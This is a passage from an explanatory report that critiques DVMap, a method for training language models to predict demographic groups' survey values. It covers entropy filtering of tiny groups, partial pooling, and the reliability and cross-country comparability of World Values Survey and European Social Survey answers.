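| Cross-demographic | 6,240 | Profiles | 48.6% accuracy for the largest version |
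| Cross-country | 7,973 | Eight countries, such as Nigeria, Iran and Mexico | Accuracy up by 16.2, 10.7, 2.8 and 5.3 points, from the smallest version to the largest |
| Cross-value | 7,340 | Seven questions | Small gains on most questions, a loss on one |

GPT-4o scored 48.5% on the cross-demographic test, only about six answers behind the smaller model, so the two effectively tied, which is still a respectable result for a small model. The same training raised the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B from 36.2% to 49.0%. These quite different models all scored 48 or 49%, which may be close to the most that eleven attributes allow, or no better than always giving the most common answer, a baseline that Zhu and colleagues don't report.

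### Groups of one

About 67.2% of the samples came from respondents whose profile, or combination of attributes, was unique in the data. A profile with one member always has zero entropy, so these respondents pass the filter automatically.

The filter removed about 9.2% of samples, leaving about 90.8%. If the 67.2% figure for single respondents is a share of the same total, they make up 67.2/90.8, or 74%, of what the paper calls high-consensus data.

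With this many attributes, many respondents are bound to have unique profiles. Even without religion and language, the categories allow 77,760 combinations in each country, while IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue page for the Brazilian data, lists only 1,762 respondents.

Profiles with two or three members don't solve the problem, because small groups often agree by luck. Suppose that 50% of the people with some profile would choose one answer, 30% a second, 15% a third and 5% a fourth. Two of them drawn at random will agree 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 36.5% of the time, even though the entropy across everyone with the profile is 1.65 bits, far from the 0 bits of a full consensus.

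| Members in the survey | Chance that all agree | Average measured entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.41 |
| 30 | Almost zero | 1.57 |
| 100 | Almost zero | 1.63 |

Measured entropy is too low in every row. The usual *plug-in* method treats the observed shares as the true ones, and *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) proves that this underestimates entropy on average. Small samples tend to miss rare answers, which makes a group seem to agree more than it does. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) calls the bias "substantial" when there are too few observations.

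Statisticians have several corrections, but none works for a group of one. The simplest, the *Miller–Madow* correction, adds (k − 1)/(2n) to an entropy calculated with natural logarithms, where k is the number of possible answers and n is the number of respondents. For one respondent and four options it adds 1.5, which is more than the maximum possible entropy of 1.39. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) instead defines k as the number of different answers that respondents gave. That number is 1 in any unanimous group, including a group of one, so the correction adds nothing.

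Arora and colleagues also describe the *jackknife*, which recalculates the entropy with each respondent left out in turn, and the *Chao–Shen* estimator, which uses the number of answers given only once to estimate how much the sample missed. Both return zero for any unanimous group, however small.

Bayesian methods avoid assigning zero entropy to a group of one by adding imaginary respondents. Adding one for each of the four options gives the group an entropy of 1.92 bits, and adding a quarter of a respondent for each gives 1.55 bits. Both figures are more sensible than zero, but they come mostly from the imaginary respondents.

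The same bias can make profiles seem to explain far more than they do. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of whether nouns of different grammatical genders attract different adjectives. The study measured the link by mutual information, which is calculated from entropies. A better estimator nearly halved the effect, though it remained statistically significant in five of seven languages. Demographic profiles are an extreme case. If every profile has one member, the entropy within profiles is zero, so the profiles appear to explain all disagreement, even if the attributes were assigned at random.

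The base of the logarithm doesn't affect DVMap's filter, because an entropy of zero is zero in any base, but it matters for the paper's claim that nearly half of the survey's questions have an entropy above 1.0 in the United States. If 80% of people choose one answer, 10% a second and 5% each of two others, the entropy is 1.02 in bits but 0.71 with natural logarithms. In bits, then, a question with broad agreement would count as evidence of widespread disagreement. The figure probably uses natural logarithms, which would make the claim stronger, since a four-option question then passes 1.0 only when answers are more divided, such as 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. Readers who reuse the figure would need to know which base it uses.

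### What the filter does to shared profiles

Some of the agreement in shared profiles may be real. If the percentages have the same base, 23.6 of the 32.8 points passed the filter, or 72%. By comparison, Desmet and colleagues estimate that two people from the same country agree on the average survey question only about 47% of the time. But the sixteen questions include the importance of family, on which most people agree, and merging ten-step scales into three levels makes agreement more likely.

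A permutation test, like the one Prabhakaran and colleagues used, could separate real agreement from chance. It would shuffle the answers to each question within each country and count how many shared profiles still pass. If nearly as many pass as before, the other ten attributes contribute very little.

The filter also exaggerates majorities. Suppose that 60% of the people with some profile would say yes to a question and 40% would say no. If the survey includes two of them, both say yes 36% of the time and both say no 16% of the time. The filter drops the other 48% of pairs, which disagree. Among the pairs it keeps, 69% answer yes. With three people per profile, the figure rises to 77%. A model trained on these profiles would learn that opinion is more lopsided than it is.

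Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model scored 44.3% before training, 46.5% when they kept divided profiles and trained on the majority answer, and 47.9% with the strict filter. They conclude that divided profiles add noise.

The gap of 1.4 points is about 87 answers in a test of 6,240. If the two models' errors were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. Comparing the models question by question or repeating the training might be more decisive. The alternative was also fairly weak. Two people who disagree have no majority, so the researchers had to leave such pairs out or break the tie. A stronger alternative would train on every respondent's own answer, even when people with the same profile disagree.

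### What the three tests can show

The cross-demographic test uses profiles that never appear in training, so the models can't have memorised them. But the test profiles come from the same filtered corpus, which leaves out cases where people with the same profile disagreed. In those cases, a single answer per profile is sure to be wrong for someone. The omission probably has a modest effect on the score, because most of the corpus consists of profiles with only one respondent, which the filter doesn't touch. For the same reason, the test mainly measures how well a model predicts one person's answer from eleven attributes, which is reasonable to measure but isn't evidence about group consensus.

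Much of the −0.857 correlation between a question's entropy and the model's accuracy follows from arithmetic, though Zhu and colleagues interpret it as a sociological insight about controversial values. A model that ignored the profile and always gave the most common answer would be right 90% of the time on a question where 90% of people agree, and 30% of the time on a question where only 30% of people give the most common answer.

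Their boldest conclusion is that values are "not rigidly bound" to countries and depend largely on personal attributes that work similarly across cultures. They base this on the cross-country test, where accuracy rose in countries absent from training. However, the prompt still names the country, so a model asked to play a Nigerian can use what it learned about Nigeria from ordinary text before it was trained on survey profiles. To support the conclusion, the researchers would need to remove the country from the prompt, or replace it with another, and show that accuracy barely falls.

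The two smallest models also gained the most, and started from the lowest scores. Some of their improvement may come from learning how people almost everywhere answer these questions, such as that family is very important. That would raise accuracy in Nigeria and Mexico without teaching the models anything about how income or religion shapes values.

The average cross-value gain in accuracy is 1.8 points, but it disappears without the question about confidence in the courts. Accuracy on that question, which closely resembles a training question about the police, rose by 13.0 points. Accuracy fell by 6.0 points on trust in strangers, apparently because the model carried over the high trust that people place in those they know. The other five changes ranged from zero to 3.2 points.

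Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles, which they call "sociological roles", leave out personality and personal experience. They also note that the survey covers a single point in time and may underrepresent marginalised groups, and that multiple-choice tests can't show how a model would talk in an open conversation. The training did no visible harm to the model's general abilities, since its scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than half a percentage point.

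### Flipping one attribute

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the models are too sensitive to income. They switched high and low income in 5,446 profiles, kept the other ten attributes the same, and counted how often the predicted answer changed. On subjects such as religion and trust, DVMap models changed their answers less often than untrained ones, which the researchers interpret as robustness.

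The DVMap paper's main example is a widowed, retired Russian woman. When her income rises, the untrained model changes its prediction from "rather happy" to "very happy", while the DVMap model still predicts "rather happy". The paper regards the DVMap model's prediction as wiser, because a higher income doesn't make up for the loss of a spouse.

If the survey shows that richer widows in Russia do report being happier, the untrained model was right to change its answer. A model that ignored income completely would get a perfect score on this test, because it would never change its answer. The result also seems to conflict with the random forest analysis, in which income was one of the better predictors of some values. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so it would help to know how often each model changes its answer when the profile stays the same.

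Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, use a better standard. They change one attribute, hold the rest of the profile fixed, and compare the shift in the model's answers with the shift between matching groups in the survey. Suppose that 70% of college-educated, married, rural German men agree with a statement, but only 55% of otherwise similar men without a degree do. The real shift is 15 points. Luo and colleagues would classify a model's behaviour as follows:

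| Shift in the model's answers | Verdict |
|---|---|
| About 15 points | Aligned |
| 30 points | Stereotyping, because the model exaggerates the difference |
| 2 points | Erasure, because it understates the difference |
| −5 points | Flipped, because it reverses the difference |

By this standard, a model whose answers never change with income fails wherever income makes a real difference. Luo and colleagues caution that the survey shifts are associations, so getting a degree would not necessarily change a man's answer by 15 points.

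They also trained a model to reproduce the shifts, and scored it on how closely its spread of answers matched the survey's, with 100 as a perfect match. When profiles specified all four attributes (gender, education, marital status, and urban or rural residence), the trained model averaged 85.4 across 14 countries, compared with 80.6 for the untrained model. A model trained only on each group's most common answer averaged 79.3. This result is a warning for methods like DVMap that reward a single answer, although a measure based on the whole spread is bound to penalise them.

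### How many people a profile needs

DVMap has no minimum group size. Luo and colleagues require at least ten respondents on each side of a comparison. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires thirty. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents in the United States, has the strictest rule and excludes any category of an attribute with fewer than 100 people.

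The table shows what each minimum would mean for the 1,762 Brazilians. The margin of error is for a group that splits evenly on a yes-or-no question.

| Minimum size | Margin of error | Most profiles Brazil could support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 176 |
| 30 | ±18 points | 58 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 17 |

If each profile needs at least thirty respondents, the Brazilian sample could support at most five yes-or-no attributes, which define 32 profiles, and only if respondents were spread evenly across them. Real attributes divide respondents much less evenly. Suppose half of the respondents are women, half are married, half are Catholic, 40% have low incomes and 15% are retired, and that these attributes are unrelated. About 13 respondents would then be married, retired, low-income Catholic women. Dividing them by four levels of education would leave about three in each group.

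The number of respondents needed also depends on the question. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014), plug-in entropy is reliable only when the sample is much larger than the number of possible answers. Thirty people may be enough for a yes-or-no question but too few for a ten-step scale.

Tan and colleagues used coarser groups so that each would include more people. They took 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 questions and grouped the respondents by at most two of four attributes (sex, age, ethnicity and religion), which gave 98 groups. They then tested how well language models could predict each group's most common answer. On combinations that were not in the training data, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 57.4%, and the best model they trained reached 72.0%.

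These scores are much higher than DVMap's 48.6%, but the task is easier. The most common answer in a group of fifty is more predictable than one person's answer, and a model can predict that answer correctly even when most members chose something else. On 49 of the questions, every group had the same most common answer, so a model could do well without using any information about the group. The test groups also contain the same people as the training groups, grouped differently. For example, a Malay Muslim woman counts among the Muslim women in training and among the Malay Muslims in the test.

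A larger sample would ease the trade-off, and DVMap seems to use only part of the data. According to counts from Luo and colleagues and IHSN, eight of the ten countries have 14,550 respondents in total, who could supply up to 232,800 answers to sixteen questions. Removing 9.2% of those would leave far more than 56,152, so most answers must have dropped out at some other step. If the researchers sampled respondents before looking for shared profiles, the sampling itself would have made shared profiles rarer. But even if they had used every respondent, most of the 77,760 combinations in each country would be empty.

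### Partial pooling

Survey statisticians have a standard method for small groups, called *multilevel regression with poststratification* (MRP). *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) traces this two-step method to a 1997 paper by Gelman and Little.

A regression first predicts answers from attributes. Very few people share a full profile, but many share a religion, an income bracket or an age group, so the regression can estimate the influence of each attribute from a large number of people. It then moves the prediction for each profile towards its members' actual answers, and moves it further when more of them answered. This is called *partial pooling* because it falls between treating each profile as unrelated to the others and treating all profiles as the same.

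Suppose the regression predicts that 60% of people with a certain profile would say yes, and that real profiles typically differ from such predictions by about 10 points. A reasonable approximation for the pooled estimate is

(n × observed share + 24 × predicted share) / (n + 24),

where n is the number of respondents with the profile. The 24 is the variance of individual answers (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24) divided by the variance between profiles (0.1² = 0.01). In effect, the prediction counts as much as 24 respondents.

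| Respondents with the profile | Share who said yes | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 55.4% |
| 24 | 25% | 42.5% |
| 240 | 25% | 28.2% |

DVMap would record perfect consensus on "no" for the first two profiles. Partial pooling treats one or two answers as weak evidence, so they barely change the prediction. When a profile has 240 respondents, their answers mostly determine the prediction.

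The second step, *poststratification*, produces estimates for a larger population by weighting each profile by its true share of that population, usually taken from a census. If 55% of retired people and 40% of everyone else would say yes, and 30% of adults are retired, the national estimate is 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 40 = 44.5%. Without this step, a survey in which half of the respondents were retired would have given 47.5%. A developer who only wants an estimate for one profile doesn't need poststratification.

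Pooling moves a group's estimate towards the average even when the group really is unusual. If a small religious community is unanimous on a question but the survey includes only five of its members, the formula above changes the estimate from 0% to about 50%. The only way to correct this is to interview more members.

Poststratification requires a count of the people with each combination of attributes, but census tables may not combine, say, religion with income and employment. *Bounding MrP* (2026) addresses how to estimate local opinion without such detailed data.

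MRP also normally handles one question at a time, so it can't show whether the people who value religion are also the ones who distrust strangers. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) solves this by treating each possible combination of answers as a separate outcome. That works for a few questions, but sixteen questions with four options each have more than four billion combinations.

The best argument for DVMap's training is that it may combine information across similar profiles, much as partial pooling does in a multilevel regression. All 56,152 samples adjust the same neural network, so what the model learns from one Catholic retiree affects its predictions for others. Answers from respondents with unique profiles can therefore be useful, even though they show nothing about consensus. But DVMap rewards the model for committing to one answer, whereas a multilevel regression estimates a share and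 its uncertainty.

### Predicting individuals from demographics alone

Even a perfect estimate for a profile may reveal little about any one member. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with IndieValueCatalog, which turns the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model reads some facts about a person, then predicts which statement the person would choose on each of 39 other questions. The test covered 800 people and used three different sets of 39 questions.

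The table gives the results for the simpler version of the test, which merges answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's value statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's value statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |

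Demographics clearly helped GPT-4o, and were about as useful as fifty statements of the person's own values. But always giving the world's most common answer would have scored higher. This was also true with finer answer options, where GPT-4o scored 40.7% from demographics and the most common answer scored 48.7%. DVMap's tie with GPT-4o therefore proves little without a majority baseline, although the two studies use different questions and their percentages aren't comparable.

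GPT-4o's score may understate how informative demographics are, because the model had not been trained to predict these answers. Jiang and colleagues therefore also trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version trained only on demographics reached 67.4% accuracy, about 2.5 points above always guessing the most common answer. Another, trained on value statements and given 200 of them for each new person, reached 73.5%.

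The demographic descriptions in this test used up to 31 facts about the respondent, including religion, ethnic group, income and parents' education, which is far more information than most chatbots have about their users.

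## Checking that survey answers are reliable and comparable

Even trained models predict individual survey answers only modestly well from demographics, and the answers themselves may be part of the reason. Someone who says "agree" today might say "disagree" next month without changing their mind. The same answer can also mean different things in different countries, and some people never take surveys.

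### Whether people repeat their own answers

*Test-retest reliability* is the degree to which people give the same answers when researchers ask them the same questions twice. Researchers often wait a few weeks between interviews so that people forget their first answers but few change their views.

Members of a group can't match one another's answers more often than they match their own when asked again. Suppose every member supports a policy, but each has a 15% chance of giving the wrong answer each time, perhaps by mishearing the question. One person's two answers will match 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, and so will the answers of two different members. The group's measured entropy will be 0.61 bits, although its members are unanimous.

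If two people also hold different views, they will match even less often. A person's chance of repeating an answer depends on the squares of that person's probabilities of giving each answer, while the chance that two people match depends on the squares of the group's average probabilities. The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so on average two people match no more often than one person repeats an answer, however many answer options there are. This assumes that a slip in the first interview doesn't make the same slip more likely in the second.

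Xu and Jurgens mention raters who contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. Those raters could therefore agree with one another at most about 75% of the time. Answering errors also make Zhu and colleagues' rule of keeping only profiles with zero entropy (unanimous answers) reject groups that truly agree. With a 15% error rate, a truly unanimous group of ten would pass only 20% of the time.

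Noise also makes groups look less separated, because it adds to the variance within groups but not between them. If half of the variance in people's answers is noise, an attribute that explains 8% of the variance in their stable opinions will explain only 4% of the variance in their answers. Hofstede's figure of 4.2% for country could therefore be too low. If his questions were that noisy, country would explain about 8.4% of the variance in stable opinions.

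Repeat interviews are expensive, so researchers more often check *internal consistency*, which is whether people's answers to several questions about the same value correlate. The usual measure is *Cronbach's alpha*, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect consistency, and researchers commonly treat 0.7 as acceptable. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, cite a figure of only 0.50 for some European Social Survey instruments in several countries. They regard sufficient reliability as a precondition for any valid comparison and criticize many large surveys for not documenting it.

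Alphas are low partly because the scales are short. The ESS covers ten values with 21 questions, so most values get two. By a standard formula, doubling the length of a scale with a reliability of 0.50 raises its reliability to 2 × 0.50/(1 + 0.50) = 0.67, provided the new questions are as good as the old ones. A low alpha can also result from breadth, since two questions about different sides of a value need not correlate strongly.

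Reliability can also vary by country. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) analysed ESS questions about trust in other people and in political institutions. The questions about trusting other people had a reliability above 0.76 across all countries combined, but below 0.60 in France. A country with noisier answers will look more divided, even if its people disagree no more than people elsewhere.

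Some answers may not express an opinion at all. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When people were asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, their answers four years apart were about as strongly correlated as their answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been weaker after four years. For example, a correlation of 0.4 after two years would fall to about 0.16 after four. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and the rest, who had none, answered more or less at random.

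If 60% of a group answer a yes-or-no question at random, only 70% of the group will say yes even if everyone with a real opinion does. Converse's critics, notably Christopher Achen in 1975, attributed more of the instability in answers to vague questions, which can produce unstable answers even from people who have opinions. The WVS rule against offering "don't know" aloud probably adds to the problem, because it encourages people without an opinion to choose an answer anyway.

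### How a value becomes an answer

Reliable answers may still not be comparable. Suppose a researcher wants to compare how much people in two countries value tradition, and asks them how far they agree with a statement about it. The standard way to describe their answers is

y = τ + λv + ε,

where y is the answer, v is how much the person values tradition, and ε is random error. The *intercept*, τ, is the answer to expect from someone whose v is zero. The *loading*, λ, is how much the answer rises when v rises by one.

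Suppose the loading is 0.8 in both countries and everybody's v is 1. If the intercept is 2.0 in the first country and 2.5 in the second, people in the first will average 2.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 and people in the second 2.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.3. The averages differ by half a step, though the two populations value tradition equally. The intercepts may differ because the translators chose a milder word in the second country, or because people there are readier to agree with any statement. Interviewing more people won't remove this gap, because the error is the same for everyone in a country and doesn't average out.

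*Measurement invariance* is the condition that the equation is the same in every group. Researchers distinguish several levels of it.

| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which value | Whether the value takes a similar form |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the value is linked to other things, such as age |
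| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the value |
| Strict | The variance of the error as well | How widely the answers spread |

Most tests stop at the scalar level because most researchers want to compare averages. Comparing consensus also requires checking that the error variance is equal across groups, because the variance of a group's answers is λ² times the variance of the value, plus the error variance, where λ is the loading. If two groups both have a loading of 0.8 and a value variance of 1, the value contributes 0.64 to the variance of each group's answers. With error variances of 0.36 and 0.86, the answers have variances of 1.0 and 1.5. The second group looks 50% more divided, even though values vary equally in both groups.

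### Testing for invariance

Researchers can't detect a difference in intercepts from a single question, because they see only the answers, not the value behind them. With several questions about the same value, they can check whether the gap between countries is different on one of them. If two countries have the same average on two questions about tradition but differ by half a step on a third, the third question probably has a different intercept in each country.

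The usual method is *multi-group confirmatory factor analysis*. The researcher fits the equation to all the countries at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ between countries, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and then forcing the intercepts to be equal too. Each restriction makes the equation fit the data at least a little worse. If the fit gets much worse, the researcher concludes that the restriction is false.

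A chi-squared test can be used to check this, but with tens of thousands of respondents it rejects the restriction over even trivial differences. Many researchers instead use cut-offs that Fang Fang Chen proposed in 2007. The restriction is acceptable if it lowers the *comparative fit index* (CFI), on which 1 is a perfect fit, by no more than 0.01, and raises the *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA), on which 0 is perfect, by no more than 0.015.

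Exact scalar invariance rarely holds across many countries, so statisticians have developed looser tests. One Bayesian approach lets loadings and intercepts differ slightly between countries. Another method, *alignment*, finds the largest set of countries in which each loading or intercept is about the same, and adjusts the scores of the countries that don't fit. Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén, who developed alignment, first suggested that comparisons are usually safe if no more than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ, but have since accepted higher shares.

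None of these tests can detect a bias that affects every question equally. If all three questions about tradition shift by half a step in one country, the result looks exactly like a real difference of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in the value.

Because of the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round of the ESS replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. People tend to give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer, so the switch probably lowered reported trust in those countries, regardless of how trusting people were. Bratt checked whether an invariance test would detect the change, and concludes that invariance doesn't guarantee equivalent measurements.

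The tests also don't show why a question fails. Researchers can investigate by asking respondents what they had in mind, since even a perfectly translated question can mean different things to different people. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a study by Katharina Meitinger in which a question about pride in the country's social security system failed the test. When she asked people in an online survey to explain their answers, she found that "social security system" meant different things in different countries. Leitgöb and colleagues also point out that people in some cultures understand happiness as a personal achievement, while people in others understand it as being connected to other people.

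### Response styles that look like consensus

Some people choose the ends of a scale whenever they can, others avoid them, and some agree with almost any statement. These habits are called *response styles*. If a habit is more common in one group than another, it can change how united the groups appear.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 90 of 100 people favour a statement and 10 oppose it. Half of each side picks the stronger option in the first group, and everyone does in the second.

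| Group | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Entropy (bits) | Agreement index A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed style | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Extreme style | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Measured by entropy, the second group is close to a consensus and the first isn't, yet both groups have the same number of people on each side. Van der Eijk's agreement index is much less sensitive to how strongly people express their answers. Merging "strongly agree" with "agree", and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", removes the effect altogether and leaves both groups with an entropy of 0.47. Researchers who find an unusually united group should try this before they attribute the agreement to shared values. If the difference in agreement disappears, the groups differed in how strongly they expressed themselves. One group may really have felt more strongly,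 but researchers can't tell from the answers alone.

If a group's answers are spread evenly across a four-point scale, an extreme response style cuts their entropy from 2 bits to 1, even though the group's members have moved to opposite ends of the scale.

Including opposite statements about the same value helps detect people who agree with everything. Someone who agrees both that obedience matters most in a child and that it matters least is probably not expressing a view about obedience. For Schwartz's questions, researchers often subtract each person's average rating across all 21 items from their score on each value. The scores then show the person's order of priorities, and someone who calls everything important no longer scores high on every value.

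A survey scale can make people seem to agree more than they do when their opinions are close to one end of it. On a scale from 1 to 10, a group that averages 5.5 can have a standard deviation as high as 4.5, but one that averages 9.5 can't exceed about 2.1. A devout person and a fairly religious one may both choose 10, the highest option, for the importance of God, so the survey records perfect agreement even though their views differ. This limit also affects tests of invariance, and it became central to an argument over the World Values Survey.

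### The dispute over the World Values Survey

In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods published a test of the value orientations that researchers calculate from the WVS. As Wightman and colleagues summarise it, the orientations lack the configural and metric invariance that meaningful comparisons require, except among rich post-industrial democracies. Without configural invariance, questions meant to measure one value don't even go together in the same way across countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), Maksim Rudnev writes that he and Hermann Dülmer had tried such a test earlier, but the countries differed so much that their models never reached a solution.

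Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart defended the survey in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argue that a measure should be judged by its *external linkages*, meaning how well it predicts what it should predict. They found that an index such as *emancipative values*, which measures support for personal freedom and equal opportunity, can have no internal coherence among individuals and still be strongly related to other characteristics of countries. In a reply that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel also argued that demanding internal coherence leads scholars to discard measures with meaningful and powerful links to other things.

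Part of the disagreement is over what an index is. In the equation above, the value causes the answers, so the answers to different questions should be correlated, and psychologists call this a *reflective* measure. In a *formative* measure, the answers add up to the thing being measured. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a survey can measure by adding up people's beer, wine and spirits, even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine. If emancipative values are like alcohol consumption, it doesn't matter much that support for gender equality and support for free speech are unrelated in some countries.

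*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023; first published online in 2021), which Inglehart co-wrote, argues that failed invariance tests are largely a product of scales with fixed ends. Suppose that everybody who accepts divorce also accepts contraception. If 50% of a country accept divorce and 65% accept contraception, the correlation between the two answers is 0.73. If only 5% accept divorce and 20% accept contraception, it is 0.46. Both countries follow the same rule and have the same 15-point gap, but the correlation is weaker in the second because opinion there is close to one end of the scale. A researcher testing for invariance could take the weaker correlation as a sign that the questions mean different things in the two countries.

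*Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (2024) supports this account with data on attitudes to sexual freedom. Differences between countries in how strongly answers to the questions correlated almost entirely reflected differences in how much the answers varied. Answers varied least in countries where the average was near an end of the scale.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, raise three objections. First, they say that Welzel and his co-authors give too little theoretical reason to treat values as formative. Second, they point out that some versions of factor analysis are designed for ordered answer options and estimate how the underlying opinions are related, not how the recorded answers are. In the example about divorce and contraception, such a method could detect that the two countries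 follow the same rule. Third, they argue that external linkages can't replace a test of comparability, because comparing a measure's links across countries already assumes that the measure is comparable. Welzel and two colleagues replied in *Against the Mainstream* that standard tests remain inconclusive when averages differ widely on scales with fixed ends.

The third objection is the most damaging to defenders of the WVS. If people in democracies feel freer to tell an interviewer that they support gender equality, the index will be higher in democracies. Its correlation with democracy will then seem to confirm that the index is valid, even if the correlation comes partly from people's candour. A simulation in *The mismeasure of comparability* shows how this can happen. Differences in intercepts generally made correlations between countries' scores and outside measures weaker and less stable,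 but bias in the same direction as the value inflated the correlations, and bias in the opposite direction suppressed them.

That simulation was a response to *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), which argues that invariance is rarely an appropriate requirement in comparative psychology. According to the article, the requirement grew out of concern about fairness in selecting individuals, for instance by intelligence tests, where a test that favours one group does harm. Researchers who compare societies have a different aim, and may want to study the cultural influences on the answers.

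Welzel and Inglehart argue that an index can work for countries even if its items don't correlate well among the people in them. But that doesn't help a chatbot developer who wants to know what one Egyptian or Nigerian user values. Critics of invariance testing are right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. Still, a developer who treats the answers as values needs some evidence that people understood the questions in the same way, and a failed test doesn't provide it.

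Invariance matters less if a developer only wants to predict survey answers. In the example about tradition, a model trained to answer 2.8 for one country and 3.3 for the other would score perfectly, whatever caused the gap. The gap becomes a problem if the model then treats users from the second country as more traditional in conversation. Zhu and colleagues train on sixteen separate questions, so they can't test for invariance, which would require several questions about each value.

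### Stronger results in Europe

Schwartz's questions in the European Social Survey have done better. Wightman and colleagues cite two studies, by Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz in 2008 and by Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz in 2011, that found stronger cross-national validity and metric invariance. The first used data from 20 countries in 2002 and 2003. Metric invariance lets researchers test whether, and by how much, older people value tradition more than younger people in both Spain and Sweden. To say that Spaniards value tradition more than Swedes, they would also need scalar invariance, which studies of Schwartz's scale have repeatedly had trouble establishing.

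The ESS value questions are more comparable between countries that conducted the interviews in the same language. The number of questions may also affect comparability. Cieciuch and Davidov tested a longer version of Schwartz's scale, with 40 questions instead of 21, on 1,204 people in Poland and Germany. All ten values except stimulation reached partial scalar invariance, meaning that the two countries shared enough intercepts for researchers to compare averages.

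Comparing the two surveys this way isn't entirely fair to the WVS. The ESS covers Europe and Israel, where people's schooling, politics and familiarity with surveys are relatively similar, whereas the WVS covers the world. Alemán and Woods also found that the WVS did better among rich democracies. A fair comparison would ask the same people both sets of questions.

The most extensive recent test suggests that failing an invariance test may have little effect on comparisons between countries. Bratt used 546,954 interviews from 39 countries and all eleven rounds of the ESS, from 2002 to 2024. The questions about trust partly met Chen's cut-offs for metric invariance but failed those for scalar invariance. With alignment, fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differed for trust in other people, and between 20% and 41% differed for political trust.

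Bratt then compared each country's simple average of the answers with a score that used alignment to correct for the differences in loadings and intercepts. The two correlated at 0.994 or higher for trust in other people and at 0.983 or higher for political trust. Even a single question ranked countries nearly the same way as the corrected scores, with correlations of about 0.96 or higher.

The tests are still necessary despite these figures. Bratt notes that even with a correlation of 0.98, the error for one or two countries can be large if all the others match closely. Simple averages also made countries look more distinct than they were. In the eleventh round, the confidence intervals for political trust overlapped in 5.5% of comparisons between countries when Bratt used simple averages, but in 10.1% when he used the corrected scores. Trust varies so much across Europe that a small bias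 seldom changes the order of countries. A bias of 0.2 points hardly matters when two countries differ by 2 points, but it could create or erase a 0.2-point gap between two age groups.

The questions that fail can also change from one round to the next. Among the twelve countries that took part in every round, the question about whether people try to be fair repeatedly worked differently in France, and the question about trust in the legal system did so in Finland. Many other exceptions did not persist, so a researcher who corrects for every exception in one survey may be correcting for chance differences. Comparing a country with itself over time was safer, since only two of 31 countries had more than 20% of loadings and intercepts differ between rounds.

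### Groups inside one country

Two groups can share a country and a language but still understand a question differently. When psychologists gave Black and white college students in the United States a questionnaire about moral concerns, answers to the same questions clustered together in both groups, but scalar invariance failed, so a gap between the two averages might come partly from how the students used the scale. Leitgöb and colleagues mention similar problems in Germany, where questions about health and life satisfaction weren't fully comparable between the host population and Arabic-speaking refugees.

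Education could have such an effect too. Long or abstract questions are harder for people with little schooling, and if they guess more often, their answers will be noisier. They would then look more divided than graduates even if they agreed on values just as much. Education is among the better predictors of survey answers in the United States, so it would be useful to know how much of its influence comes from how people handle questionnaires.

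Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, looked for age differences in how people rate hate speech. They had 170 people judge one hateful and one neutral post on a range of statements, such as "This post encourages violence," instead of asking whether each post was hateful. After analysing which statements had correlated ratings, they kept thirteen that measured five aspects of hate speech, including a tendency to violence and groundless accusation.

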